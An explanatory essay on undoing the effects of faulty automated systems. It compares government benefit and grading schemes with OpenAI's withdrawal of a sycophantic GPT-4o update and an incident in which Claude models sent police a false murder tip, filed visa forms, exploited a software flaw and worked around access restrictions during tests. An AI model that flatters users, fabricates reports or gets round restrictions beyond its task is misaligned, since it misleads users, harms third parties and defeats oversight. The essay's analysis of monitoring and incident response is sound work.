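Restoring an earlier version of a program can take only hours, but undoing what the faulty version decided or did is a separate task. England finished it in a day for most grades, while the Netherlands has not finished after seven years. AI companies face both tasks. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a bad update within days, and in 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its models had sent the police a false tip two months earlier.

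### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
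| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users are back on the previous version, with paid users to follow |

The last entry comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

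The first warning came before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results looked good, including a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Users would be expected to like a model that flatters them, so the trial was badly suited to catching the fault. Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem, since its rising recoveries included money from false fraud findings.

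OpenAI's release checks also had no specific test for this eagerness to please, known as sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company initially attributed the problem to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them did something harmful on the model's advice, that would be 5,000 people. The rollback could not help them, and the improvements OpenAI promised were to testing, approval and announcements. Identifying those 5,000 people would be very hard, but a notice on every conversation from the days when that version was live would have reached them and taken little work.

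### A false tip that no rollback could withdraw

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, told Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was in an automated test that required it to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

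According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, bringing the total delay to 81 days, and published a report on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that most of these were what the company calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping.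 Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and the known outcomes support this. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tip ended up in the police website's spam and no investigator saw it, and that the State Department processed none of the 20 incomplete visa applications Claude models had filed. But Anthropic was partly lucky, because the receiving agencies prevented the harm.

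Restoring an older model would not have withdrawn the tip to the police. Anthropic had to find the tip and tell the police, who had to look it up in their records and check whether anyone had passed it on. If a detective had questioned somebody because of the tip, only the police could have corrected that. Anthropic also shut down the test, added a validation step to future tests and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

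### Preparing to undo a system's effects

Both kinds of rollback depend on preparations that an organisation makes before release, all of which take money or effort. The most basic is a fallback that still works. England could return to teachers' grades and OpenAI to the previous version of GPT-4o, but Michigan had cut staff who could have done the work by hand. Keeping a fallback means paying to maintain two systems. The organisation also has to practise using the fallback regularly, because old software becomes incompatible with the programs around it and officials who know the old procedure leave.

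The release should also be gradual, with a cap on the number of cases. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks at no more than 50 a week. A batch of 50 will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 40% of cases, but it has only a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing any example of a fault that affects 1%. HMRC would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance, and somebody would have to check them properly. The cap has to rise as results come in, because a low cap makes the release slow. Even at 100 a week, HMRC would have needed more than four and a half years to open the 24,170 enquiries of its first rollout.

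Those results have to include harm as well as savings, which Michigan's did not. Complaints and appeals are not enough to measure harm, because about 93% of people with fraud findings in Michigan never appealed. A random sample of about 400 decisions would measure the error rate to within 5 percentage points. Checking them at three hours each would take one person around eight months. That is very little work for a scheme like Robodebt, which officials expected to save A$1.2 billion.

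Somebody then has to act on the figures. HMRC had no single senior official in charge of its scheme and, despite having weekly data, did not stop it until more than 20,000 families had lost their payments. An organisation should therefore set a threshold in advance and name a person who may stop the system when the figures reach it. That person should not also be responsible for the savings. Sooner or later they will stop a system that was working properly, and if that damages their career, their successor will wait too long. The organisation should also test that it can stop the system, since 45 Australian jobseekers lost their benefits after the department had officially paused the cancellations.

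An organisation can find the people affected only if it has logged which software version and data produced each decision. Australia's records were good enough to refund Robodebt debts without people having to apply, but many Dutch tax files were not complete enough to do the same.

Searching a log can be a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. In August it noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. A complete log also takes up storage and puts privacy at risk. The Dutch authority got into trouble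 partly for keeping data on second nationalities that it should have erased.

Decisions do less damage if they don't take effect while the person is disputing them. Grant Bauserman protested on time, but Michigan still took his tax refund six months later. HMRC now waits a month for an answer before it suspends a payment. Waiting costs money when the person was not entitled to the payment, though for HMRC the sum would have been small. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can similarly hold a form until a person approves it. This makes the agent slower, and somebody who has to approve hundreds of forms a day may stop reading them.

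Finally, the organisation should be able to correct all affected cases automatically, as England did with its grades, instead of assessing them one by one, as the Netherlands did. In the opening example, where the system ran for 30 weeks and the wait was 50 weeks, the harm came to 780,000 person-weeks. Cutting the wait to two weeks reduces the harm to 204,000 person-weeks.

Automatic correction also benefits some people who were correctly accused. Suppose each decision is worth $2,000. If 85% are wrong, as with Michigan's fully automated findings, cancelling them all gives up an average of $300 per case. Checking every file only makes sense if it costs less than $300 per case, and the harm that delay does to wrongly accused people lowers that limit. If only 10% are wrong, cancelling them all gives up an average of $1,800 per case, and the agency should probably check.

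### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on withdrawing a system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. They also include the evaluation of school exams, according to Euronews (2025), which reported that the European Commission had proposed delaying these duties.

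The amending regulation delaying the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start, according to the law firm Cooley. The industry association Leaseurope reports that the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

| Duty for stand-alone high-risk systems | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
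| Monitor the system in use, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it presents a risk | The organisation using it | 2 December 2027 |
| Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | Its developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Track its performance after release, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Its developer | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

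The last date is uncertain because the duties to track performance and report incidents are in a chapter outside the delay, but they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are delayed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply.

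These rules would have affected the Dutch risk model more than the other benefit systems. The model had learned from past applications, and the tax authority would have had to monitor it and keep logs. But six months of logs would have been little use to parents who had to explain events from ten years earlier, and the all-or-nothing approach was a legal interpretation, not software. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people. It is debatable whether Ofqual's formula would have counted as AI.

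US federal agencies have had separate rules since April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices such as testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must safely end any use that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This is closer to a duty to stop than anything the officials in Michigan faced, but it would not have applied to them, because they worked for a state and the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

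On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House moved to require AI companies to report incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Officials said companies must notify the affected parties and fix security incidents that involve their models. The visa applications prompted this action, the first by a new White House task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In the Philadelphia case, such a rule could have shortened the nine days between discovery and notification, but not the 72 days before discovery, because companies can report only the incidents they have noticed.

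In 2023, Australia's government accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation for a legal framework for automated decisions. It consulted the public on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but the law still did not seem close to passing in late 2026.

From 10 December 2026, a narrower privacy rule will require most federal agencies and larger companies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The requirement covers programs that follow simple rules as well as AI. But the public already knew by 2017 that Robodebt used a computer. It did not know that government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality.

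Since February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally let organisations make more of their significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and have a human review it on request. HMRC says its staff decided to suspend each Child Benefit payment. If their involvement was meaningful, these safeguards would not have applied. Even if they had applied, parents could already contest the suspensions, and would still have gone without the money in the meantime.

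None of these rules requires an agency to find everyone a faulty system has affected and correct their cases without being asked. Making a system illegal also does little if nobody enforces the law, since Robodebt was unlawful from the start. Requiring agencies to report to an outside body looks more promising. If Human Services had been required to send its pilot results to a regulator in June 2015, somebody outside the two departments would have seen them more than four years before Robodebt was stopped. Officials who misled the Ombudsman might have misled a regulator too, but they would have had to do it much earlier and about specific figures.

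### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of the government systems followed simple rules, so their errors had a pattern. Averaging was unreliable in the same way every time, so a list of the debts calculated that way identified the doubtful ones. A learned model, however, can be wrong in ten cases that look no different from the 90 it gets right.

Running a better model over the old cases helps only partly. Suppose the old version gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 10% of cases, the new one does so in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 14% of cases, and the new version will be wrong in about a third of those. An agency that simply accepted the new answers would create new victims while helping the old ones. Having officials check only the 14% would take much less work than checking every case, but it would miss the cases where both versions are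 wrong. There could be many of these, because models with similar training probably share many errors.

An earlier version of a learned model may be easier to restore than an earlier government procedure, because the model is a file, while the procedure also needs people who remember how it worked.

Rolling back a model everywhere requires the developer to control every copy. Some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. The company can take down its own copy and publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch, and a regulator's recall order will not remove the copies on most private computers. The developer can still release in stages by offering the model through its own service first and publishing the weights later. But published weights also let users test the model themselves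 and go back to an old version whenever they like.

A quick stop can also do harm. England's return to teachers' grades inflated the results, and universities had to cope with the consequences. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access protects other people's websites, but the company may now learn less from its tests about how its models behave online. The harm depends on what happens when the system is off. Switching off a program that accuses people of fraud lets them keep their money while officials look into it, but switching off one that pays benefits leaves everyone unpaid. An agency that automates payments therefore needs another way to pay people before it needs an off switch.
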